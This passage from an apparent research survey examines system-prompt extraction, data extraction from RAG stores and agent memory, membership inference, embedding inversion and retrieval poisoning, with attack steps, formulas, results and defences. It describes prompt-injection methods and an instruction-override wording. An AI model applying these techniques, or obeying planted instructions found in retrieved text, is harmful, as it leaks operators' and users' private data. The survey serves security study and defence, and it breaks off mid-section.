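|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| JustAsk | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

With three attempts, simply asking worked better than JustAsk. With ten, JustAsk did only slightly better than choosing strategies at random. The scoring rule seems to help JustAsk find a good strategy sooner, but most of the improvement over a plain request comes from having a variety of strategies. This matches what Zhang and colleagues found for jailbreaks. In another comparison with three attempts per model, a fixed list of older attacks called Raccoon did much better than JustAsk on two models, about the same on a third and slightly worse on GPT-4o.

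*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) avoids the problem of similarity scores by counting only exact matches. The researchers put a random 16-character code in the system prompt and ordered the model never to reveal it in any form. An attacking agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code. It succeeded with 296 of 363 models (82%). The other 67 are not necessarily secure, because 50 were still in the queue and the researchers had discarded 17.

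A model can't guess a random code, so these leaks are certainly real. Each of the 296 models broke the rule at least once, though perhaps only after many attempts. A meaningless code may also be easier to extract than a password that the model recognises as sensitive, though Serpa and colleagues make no claim about this.

### Long prompts and hidden output

Li and colleagues argue that extraction is harder than earlier results suggest, because real prompts have become longer and more structured and because users often see only part of what a model writes. They describe the second obstacle with a function $f$:

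$$y=f(\mathrm{LLM}(x\mid\theta))$$

The model receives a query and the hidden system prompt, but the attacker sees only the output that the surrounding software passes on. A simple chatbot passes on everything, while an agent may remove the reasoning and tool calls and leave only a final answer or a click on the screen. When Li and colleagues tested an older attack, its results gradually worsened as prompts became more complex, and worsened again when software removed everything except the final answer.

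Their own attack, ExtraHerO, rebuilds the prompt in stages:

1. It starts from a template with the usual parts of a system prompt, such as the role, workflow, tools and output format.
2. A first round of questions produces a rough draft, which the software splits into parts.
3. For each part, one model questions the target. A second model updates the draft and describes in words what is still missing, and the first model uses that description to write the next question.
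4. A third model tracks how many new words each answer adds and whether the description of the gaps is still changing. It stops the stage when both have settled. If new words keep appearing while the gaps stay the same, it treats the answers as probable inventions and restarts.
5. The software combines the parts into one prompt.

Li and colleagues tested ExtraHerO on six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers through the screen. The attack used a web page that displayed a question and an input field. The agent typed its answer into the field, where the attacker could read it. This setup can give an outsider the feedback that is normally missing, but the attacker here could also restart the agent's session after a refusal, which an ordinary website owner can't do.

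Besides overall similarity, they measured *keyword recall*, the share of the true prompt's specific terms, such as tool names and parameters, that appear in the recovered version. They used five older attacks for comparison.

| Agent | Platform | Similarity, ExtraHerO | Keyword recall, ExtraHerO | Keyword recall, best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82.5% | 76.9% | 0% |
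| AppAgent | Phone | 82.5% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| BrowserUse | Web | 86.2% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| SeeAct | Web | 78.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Agent-S | Computer | 86.8% | 34.6% | 8.7% |
| UFO | Computer | 79.3% | 17.1% | 3.3% |

ExtraHerO did at least as well as the older attacks on every agent, but on five of the six it missed about two thirds or more of the keywords. The similarity scores barely reflect this. The prompt recovered from SeeAct contained 4% of the keywords but had a similarity of 78%, and one older attack on MobileAgent reached 74% without recovering any keywords. Zheng and colleagues used a different embedding model, so their 0.7 isn't directly comparable to 70% here, but a score in that range doesn't guarantee that the attacker has learned anything specific.

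Keyword recall is also flawed, because it doesn't penalise invented content. ExtraHerO's version of the warehouse prompt contains every keyword, but it adds several duties that aren't in the original, such as quality control and regulatory compliance, so an attacker wouldn't know which parts were accurate.

All the targets ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and JustAsk was not among the five older attacks. So the decline Li and colleagues measured doesn't show how JustAsk would perform on long prompts or how ExtraHerO would perform on newer models.

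### Does a recovered prompt help the next attack?

Li and colleagues also tried to measure what a recovered prompt is worth to an attacker. They call this *adversarial utility* and define it as the rise in the success rate of a later attack:

$$\text{Adversarial utility}(\theta')=\mathrm{ASR}_{\theta'}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without}}$$

Here $\theta'$ is the recovered prompt. In the chatbot test, the later attack was a prompt injection that tried to make the model print a specific phrase. It succeeded 13.3% of the time without a recovered prompt and 76.7% of the time with the prompt ExtraHerO recovered, a utility of about 63 percentage points.

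However, the two injections also differed in wording. Without the recovered prompt, the attacker told the model to ignore its instructions and print the phrase, but with it, the attacker asked for the phrase as an acknowledgement of the text that followed. The second wording may work better regardless of the recovered prompt.

One of the older attacks recovered only 0.3% of the keywords, but the injection that used its nearly worthless version of the prompt still succeeded 40.7% of the time. As a rough estimate, about 27 of the 63 points may come from the wording, or from adding any text that resembles a system prompt. A fairer test would keep the second wording and replace the recovered prompt with one from an unrelated product.

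To attack the agents, the attacker found the name of a task-ending action in the recovered prompt and told the agent to take it. Li and colleagues report that ExtraHerO's prompts improved adversarial utility by an average of 30.5% over the older attacks. Success dropped on BrowserUse, but the attacker could still use a tool named in the recovered prompt to send that agent to a useless page.

### Telling the model to keep the prompt secret

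The easiest defence to add is a sentence that tells the model not to reveal its instructions. About 52% of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues found had one. That doesn't prove such sentences are useless, since we would also need to know how many non-leaking applications had one.

Zheng and colleagues tested this by giving four models known prompts with three levels of protection. The simple version was one sentence. The attack-aware version was about 2,500 characters long, listed the strategies JustAsk uses and gave instructions for responding to them. The scores measure the similarity between the true and recovered prompts, so a lower score means better protection.

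| Model | No protection | "Do not reveal" | Attack-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple sentence lowered average similarity by 6.0%, and the attack-aware instructions lowered it by 18.4%. These percentages measure the drop in similarity, not the share of attacks stopped. They are hard to interpret because even a generic guess scores fairly high. If a guess scored 0.5, for example, the attack-aware instructions would have removed about 60% of the attacker's gain over guessing.

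In Li and colleagues' tests, too, an instruction against leaking protected the details of chatbot prompts much better than the similarity score suggests. When they added the instruction, ExtraHerO's similarity fell only from 81.4% to 72.6%, but its keyword recall fell from 49.9% to 14.6%. They hadn't designed ExtraHerO to get past such an instruction, so an attacker who adapted to it might recover more.

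The attack-aware test gave the developer an advantage in one respect, because the instructions described all of the attacker's strategies. A real attacker could use one that the instructions don't describe.

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation of why such instructions fail. They measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. As the model began its answer, attention shifted from the protective instruction to the attacker's query. Their defence, AREA, adds a short sequence of learned numbers after the instruction to draw attention back to it. They report that AREA resists leaks about as well as the best existing defences and interferes less with normal use. Only a company with access to the model's weights can use it.

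### Better wording, hidden prompts and output filters

Developers who can't change the model can search for better protective wording. In Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, a language model does the searching. It writes five candidate paragraphs, called shields, and software adds each one to the end of the system prompt. The software then sends 50 extraction attacks and a set of ordinary questions. The best shields and their scores go back to the model, which writes five more. With $P$ for the prompt and $S$ for the shield, the aim is

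$$\min_S L(P\oplus S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(P\oplus S)\ge\tau$$

$L$ measures how much of the prompt leaks, with most weight on the worst attacks. $U$ measures how well the model still answers ordinary questions, and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable $U$.

Jawad and Brunel compared the shields with a "do not reveal" sentence and an output filter that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words from the prompt. They ran Raccoon's 59 attacks, which the search had not used, then repeated them with an added request to answer in another language. A judge model decided whether each reply revealed the prompt's meaning. These are the average success rates on 30 prompts for typical applications.

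| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini, other language | GPT-4.1-mini, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 35% | 59% |
| "Do not reveal" | 28% | 51% | not tested | not tested |
| Five-word filter | 18% | 3% | 32% | 48% |
| Shield | 8% | 5% | 9% | 6% |

The filter works reasonably well until the attacker asks for a translation, which shares almost no five-word sequences with the original. Switching to another language played a part in 170 of the 300 successful extractions that Serpa and colleagues recorded.

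The shields did much better, and answers to ordinary questions matched the reference answers about as closely as before. Zheng and colleagues call their 18.4% the practical upper bound for defences made only of prompt text. Jawad and Brunel's results make that doubtful, although the two teams used different attacks and measures.

However, Jawad and Brunel tested the shields only with single messages from a fixed list of 59, and did not revise the messages after seeing how a shield responded. They leave multi-turn attacks to future work. Their rates are averages over single attacks, so they don't show how many of the system prompts an attacker would recover by sending all 59.

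*ProxyPrompt*, an older method that both teams describe, replaces the readable prompt with a set of numbers. These numbers make the model behave the same way on ordinary questions but are meaningless to anyone who extracts them. Finding them requires the model's weights, and most commercial interfaces accept only text, so the model's provider would have to offer this protection.

Yang and colleagues tested seven existing defences on real prompts and found that developers generally face a trade-off between preventing leaks and keeping their applications useful. Protective wording preserved normal use but stopped few leaks. Output detection and numerical prompts stopped more leaks but made the applications less useful.

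### Treating the prompt as public

Zheng and colleagues advise developers to treat system prompts as public. Serpa and colleagues quote similar advice from the security organisation OWASP, that a prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. The claim of 100% success only weakly supports this advice, but there are other reasons to follow it. Serpa and colleagues extracted an exact secret from most of the models they tested, and a developer can't know in advance whether a particular prompt can be extracted.

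The advice is easy to follow for passwords and keys. The travel planner's model can request a route without seeing the key to the mapping service, because the software can add the key when it carries out the tool call. The same applies to the previous user's password in Jain and colleagues' test.

Rules are harder to remove from the prompt because the model needs them to do its job. The shop's agent, for example, needs the refund limit in its prompt to explain it to customers. But if the refund system also enforces the limit, a fraudster who reads the prompt learns the number but can't exceed it. Exceptions that depend on the model's judgement, such as when to accept a customer's excuse, are still useful to an attacker.

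A developer who treats the prompt as public can still try to keep it hidden. A shield or an attack-aware instruction may be worth adding if the main goal is to slow down competitors, since a partial copy with invented details is less useful to them than an exact one. But these defenses shouldn't be the only protection for a customer's money.

A developer can move a key out of the model's input, but can't do the same with the documents that an agent needs to retrieve. For example, the agent can't answer a question about a customer's order without reading the order.

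## How can documents and memories be read out of a vector store?

Attackers can learn what a vector store contains in three ways. Someone who can chat with the agent can make it repeat the passages its software retrieves, or test whether a document they already have is in the store. Someone who has stolen the embeddings can try to turn them back into text without talking to the agent.

### Making the agent repeat what it retrieves

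Top-k retrieval puts only a few chunks into each input, so an attacker who wants the whole collection has to send many messages that each retrieve something new. *LeakDojo* (2026) describes each message as two parts joined together:

$$Q_i = A_i \oplus I$$

Here $A_i$ is a query whose topic determines which chunks the search returns, and $I$ is a fixed instruction to copy those chunks into the reply. Early attacks took their topics from ready-made lists, such as a public dataset of questions, and often retrieved the same chunks again.

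Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2025), in *Pirates of the RAG*, instead choose topics from words in the passages that have already leaked. They call these words *anchors* and give each one a score. The attack starts with a single common word, and each round goes as follows:

1. The attacker's software draws three anchors at random, favouring those with high scores.
2. A small language model on the attacker's computer writes a text around them. The software adds an instruction to copy the retrieved passages, and tries up to three other instructions if the agent returns none.
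3. The software embeds each returned passage and treats it as a repeat if its cosine similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.95.
4. The small model picks new anchors from the new passages, and the software updates the scores.

The update rule for the score $r_i$ of anchor $i$ is

$$r_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}\max(R) & \text{if the anchor is new}\\ \max(0,\; r_i-\gamma_i) & \text{if it appears in a repeated passage}\\ r_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

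$R$ is the set of current scores. The penalty $\gamma_i$ is between 0 and 1, and is larger for anchors that are close in meaning to the repeated passages.

In the shop, a leaked passage about kettles might contain the word "guarantee". A query about guarantees could retrieve the warranty terms, which mention repair centres and so suggest another query. Once queries about guarantees retrieve only passages the attacker already has, the score for "guarantee" falls and the attack moves to other topics. Late in the attack, new anchors start with a low score because all the other scores are low by then. The attack ends when every score reaches zero.

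Di Maio and colleagues built three agents, each with 1,000 chunks. They counted a chunk as leaked if its ROUGE-L score against a stolen passage was at least 0.5. ROUGE-L measures, from 0 to 1, how many words two texts share in the same order. For each agent, the table compares their attack with the older fixed-list attack that did best.

| Collection and model | Fixed list, 300 attacks | Anchors, 300 attacks | Anchors, until the attack stops |
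|---|---|---|---|
| Patient conversations, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 56.2% | 95.8% after 4,305 attacks |
| Wikipedia articles, Phi-3.5 mini | 20.6% | 20.1% | 78.8% after 9,805 |
| Biomedical texts, Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0% | 27.4% | 88.8% after 8,155 |

Each attack can take up to four messages, one for each copying instruction. Learning from leaked passages helped considerably on two agents, but a fixed list did just as well on the Wikipedia agent. In the first 300 attacks on that agent, the anchor attack's searches returned 34.5% of all chunks at least once, but only 20.1% of all chunks leaked, so the attacker was also limited by how reliably the model copied what it retrieved.

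The last part of a collection takes many more attacks to extract than the first. The attacker got more than half of the patient conversations in 300 attacks, then needed about 4,000 more to get another 40% of the collection. If the operator allowed 100 messages a day, the full run would take at least six weeks. Di Maio and colleagues consider such limits only partly effective because an attacker can wait. However, the delay would also give the operator time to notice the attack. The three models in the study are small and date from 2024, and a real collection may be far larger than the study's 1,000 chunks.

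### Getting more from each query

Newer attacks need fewer queries. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) works without an attacker's language model. It replaces tokens in a leaked passage until the passage's embedding is far enough from the original. It first measures how far the embedding can move, then creates several queries at evenly spaced distances, each of which must also differ from the others made from that passage. The distances are only approximate because the attacker uses a different embedding model from the target's.

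Coşğun and colleagues report recovering up to 96.9% of a collection within a fixed number of queries. Their attack needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries than earlier attacks to extract half of a collection. When software checked both the queries and the replies, the attack still extracted 50.7% to 96.3% of the collection on four of the five targets, those where it was the best attack.

Varying the queries may matter more than learning from what has already leaked. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tests six attacks on the same four datasets. An older adaptive attack called DGEA steers each query away from the chunks it has already extracted. A much simpler attack aims each query at the embedding of a random sentence from outside the collection. The paper scores each attack by the number of different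 documents retrieved, as a percentage of all retrieved results.

| Attack | Original version | Queries also forced to differ from each other |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Random sentences | 56.9 | 71.8 |

The random attack did nearly as well as DGEA at first, and did better when both had to avoid repeating their own queries. DGEA also did much worse when the attacker's embedding model differed from the target's. These scores only measure retrieval, and a retrieved document still has to appear in the reply.

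### Extraction through ordinary questions

An instruction to copy everything is easy to spot, so IKEA, the attack in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), only asks questions that a normal user might ask. The attacker needs to know only the general topic of the collection, such as medicine. IKEA starts with a list of concepts related to that topic, asks a question about one of them and records the answer. It then becomes less likely to choose concepts similar to those that led to refusals or irrelevant answers.

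After a useful answer, IKEA looks for a new concept nearby. With $q$ for the last question, $y$ for the answer and $s$ for cosine similarity, it chooses

$$w_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{w}\; s(w,q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(w,y)\ge\gamma\, s(q,y)$$

The new concept must be reasonably close to the answer but as far as possible from the question that produced that answer. Wang, Qu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5. For example, if a question about broken kettles produces an answer that mentions limescale, the next question might be about water hardness.

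Each test used 256 questions. On a medical collection, an agent running Llama 3.1 8B answered 92% of IKEA's questions despite three input defences that stopped every query from three older attacks. IKEA's "extraction efficiency" with those defences was 0.88.

That score is the number of different documents retrieved for answered questions, divided by the largest number that the queries could have retrieved. It is not the share of the collection that leaked. If the software passes four documents to the model for each question, 256 questions can retrieve at most 1,024 documents. The full medical dataset has about 112,000, so even a perfect score would mean that less than 1% of it had been retrieved.

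The score also counts a document as extracted even if little of it appears in the answer. For IKEA, the average ROUGE-L overlap between an answer and its closest document was 0.27, compared with 0.96 for DGEA when nothing blocked it. IKEA mostly gets paraphrases, which are less useful for stealing an exact contract clause but may be enough to copy a company's expertise.

Wang, Qu and colleagues built a substitute knowledge base on Pokémon from 512 rounds of questions. With the input defences in place, it answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while substitutes built using two older attacks got none right. The original system scored 94% in a separate test, so the substitute was useful but far from equivalent.

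Qi and colleagues confirm that IKEA gets past a filter for malicious intent. In their tests without defences, however, IKEA's retrieval score was 24.5, well below DGEA's 60.9. Wang, Qu and colleagues, by contrast, found IKEA far more efficient than DGEA. The two teams used different datasets, models and retrieval settings, and it is unclear which difference reversed the ranking.

An attacker who gets paraphrases also needs to know which parts came from the private documents and which the model could have written without them. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* compares the agent's answers with those of a model that has no access to those documents. A classifier uses the differences to mark the private parts, and its reported accuracy is above 90% when all the documents cover one subject area.

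A developer can make these attacks harder by requiring a minimum similarity between the query and each retrieved chunk. Qi and colleagues found that a minimum of 0.3 reduced retrieval for most attacks but had less effect on IKEA, whose questions resemble the documents. Minimums of 0.5 and 0.7 stopped nearly all of the attacks but also made the search miss many more documents that ordinary users needed.

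### Reading other people's requests from memory

Some agents save past requests with their solutions and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. The requests can contain private information, such as a patient's condition in a doctor's question about a treatment.

Telling an agent to repeat everything in its input works poorly, because the input contains tool descriptions and working instructions as well as earlier requests. The agent may also have no way to reply in text. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack, MEXTRA, that addresses both problems by giving each message two parts. One part identifies the earlier requests as the text to extract, and the other tells the agent to output them through an action it normally takes. For instance, a shopping agent that can only search and click can type the requests into the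 shop's search box.

One attack extracted stored user requests from two agents running on GPT-4o, a hospital-records agent that writes code and a shopping agent. Each had 200 requests in memory. The hospital agent retrieved four at a time and the shopping agent three. With 30 messages, the attack extracted 50 different requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent. When the messages left out the part about the output channel, it extracted 36 and six. The drop was larger for the shopping agent, presumably because the hospital agent's code can print text anyway.

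Knowing how the agent compares requests helps the attacker choose more varied messages. The hospital agent used *edit distance*, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, so the attacker varied the length of the messages. The shopping agent compared embeddings, so the attacker added words for different products. With this knowledge, the attacker used 50 messages to extract 72 requests instead of 63 from the hospital agent, and 49 instead of 32 from the shopping agent.

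Wang, He and colleagues conclude that a larger memory is riskier because it leaks more requests. But as the memory grows, the share of its requests that leaks falls sharply in these results for 30 messages.

| Requests in memory | Extracted from hospital agent | Extracted from shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 (62%) | 18 (36%) |
| 100 | 43 (43%) | 24 (24%) |
| 200 | 50 (25%) | 26 (13%) |
| 500 | 59 (12%) | 34 (7%) |

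For a given patient, the chance of exposure is therefore lower in a larger memory, at least if the attacker's budget stays the same.

All users shared one memory in these tests. Many products now give each user a separate memory, which prevents one user from retrieving another's requests.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, get around this separation with a malicious tool. Suppose a customer connects an agent to a weather service that an attacker runs. The memory software uses the service's response to search that customer's own memories. If the response also gets the agent to call the service again with the retrieved memories as arguments, the attacker receives them.

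The attacker has to send both an instruction and a topic, but sending them together distorts the search. The repeated instruction makes the embeddings of different topics more similar, so the search keeps returning the same memories. In Gao and Chen's attack, SPORE, the tool sends the instruction once, where it stays in the conversation history, and its later responses contain only topics. Many agent frameworks stop after five to 20 tool calls per request, so SPORE leaves another instruction in the history or long-term memory to restart the attack later.

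SPORE requires more than chat access because the attacker first has to get a tool into the victim's agent. In simulations with agents based on GPT-5-mini, it extracted 80.0% of the stored records when the tool could start the attack without limit, and 47.0% when users called the tool only 20 times.

### Is this document in the store?

In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a document and wants to know whether the agent can retrieve it. For example, finding a journalist's unpublished article in a company's collection might prove unauthorised copying, and finding a patient's letter in a clinic's collection would show that the patient was treated there.

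An attacker can test whether a document is in the store by asking the agent about it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that answers based on a stored document tend to be more accurate and closer to it in meaning. The attacker scores the answer on these qualities and assumes the document is stored if the score passes a threshold.

*E-MIA* (2026) picks out specific, easily checked details from the document, turns them into natural-looking questions in four formats, and totals the agent's score. For the patient's letter, a question about the date of an unusual test would be more informative than one about common symptoms, which the model could answer from its training.

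Other documents can confuse the result, because the agent may answer correctly from a similar letter. In *DCMI*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025) try to correct for this by slightly changing the query and measuring how the answer changes. The effect differs depending on whether the answer comes from the target document or from other retrieved documents. On Dify and MaxKB, two real platforms for building RAG systems, DCMI kept an advantage of 10% to 20% over the baseline attack.

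An average improvement like this doesn't say how far to trust the result for one document. That depends on two error rates and on how likely the document was to be in the store before the test. If $\pi$ is that earlier probability, $t$ is the share of stored documents that the test detects and $f$ is the share of absent documents that it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{stored}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

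Suppose a test detects 90% of stored documents and wrongly flags 10% of absent ones. If a document had a 50% chance of being in the store, a positive result raises the chance to 90%. But if the attacker is checking a long list of people and only 1% of them are patients of the clinic, a positive result means only an 8% chance that the person is a patient. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise this to about 48%.

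These numbers are illustrative, but they show why researchers should report how many stored documents a test detects at a very low false-alarm rate. Membership inference is more convincing when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular document is in the store.

### Turning embeddings back into text

Anyone who steals a whole vector store usually gets the text along with the embeddings, so they don't need to reconstruct it. Reconstruction matters when a company keeps the text elsewhere, or sends only embeddings to an outside database because it assumes nobody can read them.

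Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption was unsafe. The attacker has a stolen embedding $e$ and can use the embedding model $\phi$ that produced it. A second model, trained for the purpose, makes a first guess $x_0$ at the text. The attacker embeds the guess, and the second model uses the difference from the stolen embedding to write a better one:

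$$x_{t+1}=M\big(e,\;x_t,\;\phi(x_t)\big)$$

Given a stolen embedding of "the kettle broke after three weeks", the model might first guess "the appliance failed within a month". The guess's embedding would be close to the stolen one but not identical, and the model uses the difference to correct the wording. By repeating this step, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Longer texts were much harder to recover word for word, and OpenAI's default chunks are 800 tokens long.

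The method requires many queries to the original embedding model, and an attacker who finds only a file of embeddings may not know which model produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which learns to translate the unknown model's embeddings into those of a model the attacker has. It does not need any text for which both embeddings are known. This works because different embedding models tend to arrange texts in similar patterns, so the same topics sit near each other in each model even though the numbers differ.

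The attacker can then guess the text and correct the guess using the familiar model. The translation isn't exact, so the result is usually a rough description of the original rather than a copy, but for some pairs of models it revealed names, dates and financial details from emails. The attacker also needs a large collection of stolen embeddings to learn the translation, so the method is little help to someone who has only one.

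One protection is to add random noise to each embedding. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount of noise reduced search quality by only about 2% but cut the reconstruction score to about 13% of its original value. More noise badly damaged the search as well. The trade-off at the small amount is promising, but an attacker who trains the correcting model on noisy embeddings might recover more text.

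Adding noise to the search results is less promising. When Wang, Qu and colleagues replaced 10% of the retrieved documents with unrelated ones, IKEA's efficiency on the Pokémon collection fell from 0.56 to 0.13, but the agent's accuracy on multiple-choice questions also fell, from 92% to zero. That loss of accuracy is surprisingly large for such a small replacement, so its exact size may depend on how they implemented the defence.

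Encryption can protect the embeddings without changing which documents the search finds. With ordinary encryption, the database decrypts the embeddings before comparing them, so a stolen disk is useless without the key, but an intruder in the running system can still read them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the database compare embeddings while they are still encrypted, but it makes searches much slower. Some faster schemes keep similar texts close together after encryption, which gives an attacker information about the documents and can make the ranking less accurate.

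None of these forms of encryption prevents extraction through chat, because the agent still receives readable text. The operator can instead have the software apply access rules before each search, so that the search returns only documents the user is allowed to see.

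## How can an attacker plant text that an agent will retrieve?

Access rules control who can read a document, but not who wrote it. The shop's agent may search every product review, and any customer can post one. So an attacker who can't read the vector store may still get text into it, then wait for the agent to retrieve it while helping someone else. Researchers call this *poisoning*, and it works on both document collections and the memories that agents save from past sessions.

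### Two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a planted text must meet. Under the *retrieval condition*, the search must rank the text among the top results for the victim's question. Under the *generation condition*, the text must make the model give the attacker's answer once it is in the input. An agent can also take actions, so "effect condition" is a more general name for the second one. The chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

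$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{effect}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

To see how the first condition works, suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The embedding of the customer's question about her kettle is (0.8, 0.6), and that of the shop's returns policy is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. An instruction to send refunds to a stranger's account has little to do with kettles. If its embedding is (−0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the question is 0, and the search does not return it.

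The attacker can fix this by putting the expected question in front of the instruction. If the combined text has the embedding (0.75, 0.66), its similarity is about 0.997. Software that retrieves one passage would then pick the planted text and leave out the policy. Software that retrieves five would pick the planted text as long as it scores higher than the fifth-best legitimate passage.

The two conditions can conflict. An exact copy of the question would have a similarity of 1 but no effect on the model. Zou and colleagues therefore build the text from two parts, $P=S\oplus I$. They first write $I$, which must make the model give the wrong answer when it is the only passage the model reads. They then write $S$, which raises the similarity without weakening the effect of $I$. The simplest $S$ is the question itself.

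### Two attacks from 2024

In the main PoisonedRAG test, the attacker needed to know the question in advance and have a way to add text to the collection, such as editing a Wikipedia page. The attacker could not read the collection or query the search system or the model. Planting five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 97% of questions.

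Five texts are a tiny share of the collection, but they can fill all five results of a top-five search, leaving no genuine passage to contradict them. A single text is less effective, and Chang, Bao and colleagues report in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) that PoisonedRAG succeeded 58% of the time with one text against Llama 2 7B. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also limits the attacker to one text per question. PoisonedRAG's targets, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old.

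The attack of Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, doesn't require the attacker to know the question, but the question must contain a *trigger*, a short phrase that the attacker has prepared. The planted records contain the same phrase. The attacker searches for a trigger $x$ that moves any question $q$ into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. In slightly simplified form, the search minimises

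$$-\operatorname*{mean}_{q,n}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert+\lambda\operatorname*{mean}_{q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar E(x)\rVert$$

$E$ is the embedding model, the $c_n$ are the centres of clusters of ordinary questions, and $\bar E(x)$ is the average embedding of questions with the trigger. The first term pushes those questions away from ordinary ones, the second pulls them together, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The trigger must also read naturally and lead the model to the harmful action. Questions with the trigger are then embedded near the planted records, while other questions still retrieve legitimate records.

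Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, question answering and hospital records. With less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, the search returned a planted record 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which is closer to the 82% retrieval rate than to the 63% success rate for the whole attack.

The attacker needed access to the embedding model's internals to find the trigger, although triggers also worked on other embedding models. A bigger limitation is that the trigger must appear in the user's question. A malicious user can type it, but an outsider can't easily get a customer to include an unusual phrase in a question about a kettle.

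### Searching for ten tokens

Chang and colleagues dropped the trigger requirement and asked whether an agent would retrieve a planted instruction in response to an ordinary question. Their attacker adds a single document, can't read the others, and has no access to the internals of any model. It can send text to the embedding model's public interface and get the embeddings back.

The attack looks for a prefix, usually ten tokens long, that brings the whole document closer to the expected question. It uses the *cross-entropy method*, an older technique for searching by repeated sampling:

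1. The software keeps a table of probabilities for every possible token at each of the ten positions. All tokens start out equally likely.
2. It draws 5,000 prefixes from the table, puts each one in front of the instruction and measures the similarity to the question.
3. It keeps the best fifth of the prefixes.
4. It makes the tokens in those prefixes more likely, then returns to step 2. After 30 rounds, it uses the best prefix it has found.

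The update for token $v$ at position $i$ is

$$p_i^{\text{new}}(v)=(1-\alpha)\,p_i(v)+\alpha\,\hat p_i(v)$$

where $\hat p_i(v)$ is the token's share at that position among the best prefixes, and Chang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.55. Suppose "kettle" has a probability of 1% at the third position but appears there in 30% of the best prefixes. Its new probability is 0.45 × 1% + 0.55 × 30%, or about 17%.

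The search uses the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating that Nasr and colleagues described, but the score comes from the embedding model. It takes up to 150,000 calls, which cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's smaller embedding model.

Chang and colleagues tested the attack on 11 public collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions for each. A planted instruction with no prefix never reached the top five results. On seven collections, adding a prefix of five to ten tokens put it in the top five almost every time. On the two hardest collections, the prefix needed about 15 tokens to reach success rates that were typically above 80%. On one of those two, putting the question in front of the instruction worked only about 20% of the time.

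The attack was more likely to fail when the honest documents closely matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. On the largest collection, the fifth-best honest document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A shop with several detailed pages about broken kettles is therefore harder to attack on that topic than one with a single vague page, however many other documents each has.

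Newer and larger embedding models gave little protection. On a collection of financial questions, the planted text ranked in the top five results every time with seven of eight embedding models, and 90% of the time with the eighth, OpenAI's.

### From the search result to the action

To test the effect condition, Chang and colleagues gave agents access to one person's mailbox from the Enron email collection, wrote ten ordinary questions about the mailbox, and planted one malicious email for each question. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. "Retrieved" means that the malicious email was in the top five results.

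| Attacker's goal | Question in front: retrieved | Question in front: succeeded | Prefix and question: retrieved | Prefix and question: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force a fixed answer | 100% | 14% | 100% | 16% |
| Send a phishing link | 56% | 38% | 100% | 84% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 100% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Run code that steals a key file | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Same, with several cooperating agents | 100% | 56% | 100% | 80% |

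In four of the five rows, repeating the question was enough to get the email retrieved. The optimised prefix made a large difference to retrieval only in the second row. Its advantage is clearer on the large public collections than in a single mailbox.

Retrieval is also weak evidence that an agent will act on the planted text. In the fourth row, the agent read the email every time but almost never ran the code. The code ran much more often with several agents, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running it never saw the email and trusted the code because it came from a teammate. But they also changed the malicious instructions for that test, so the number of agents may not explain the whole increase.

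### When a second model ranks the results

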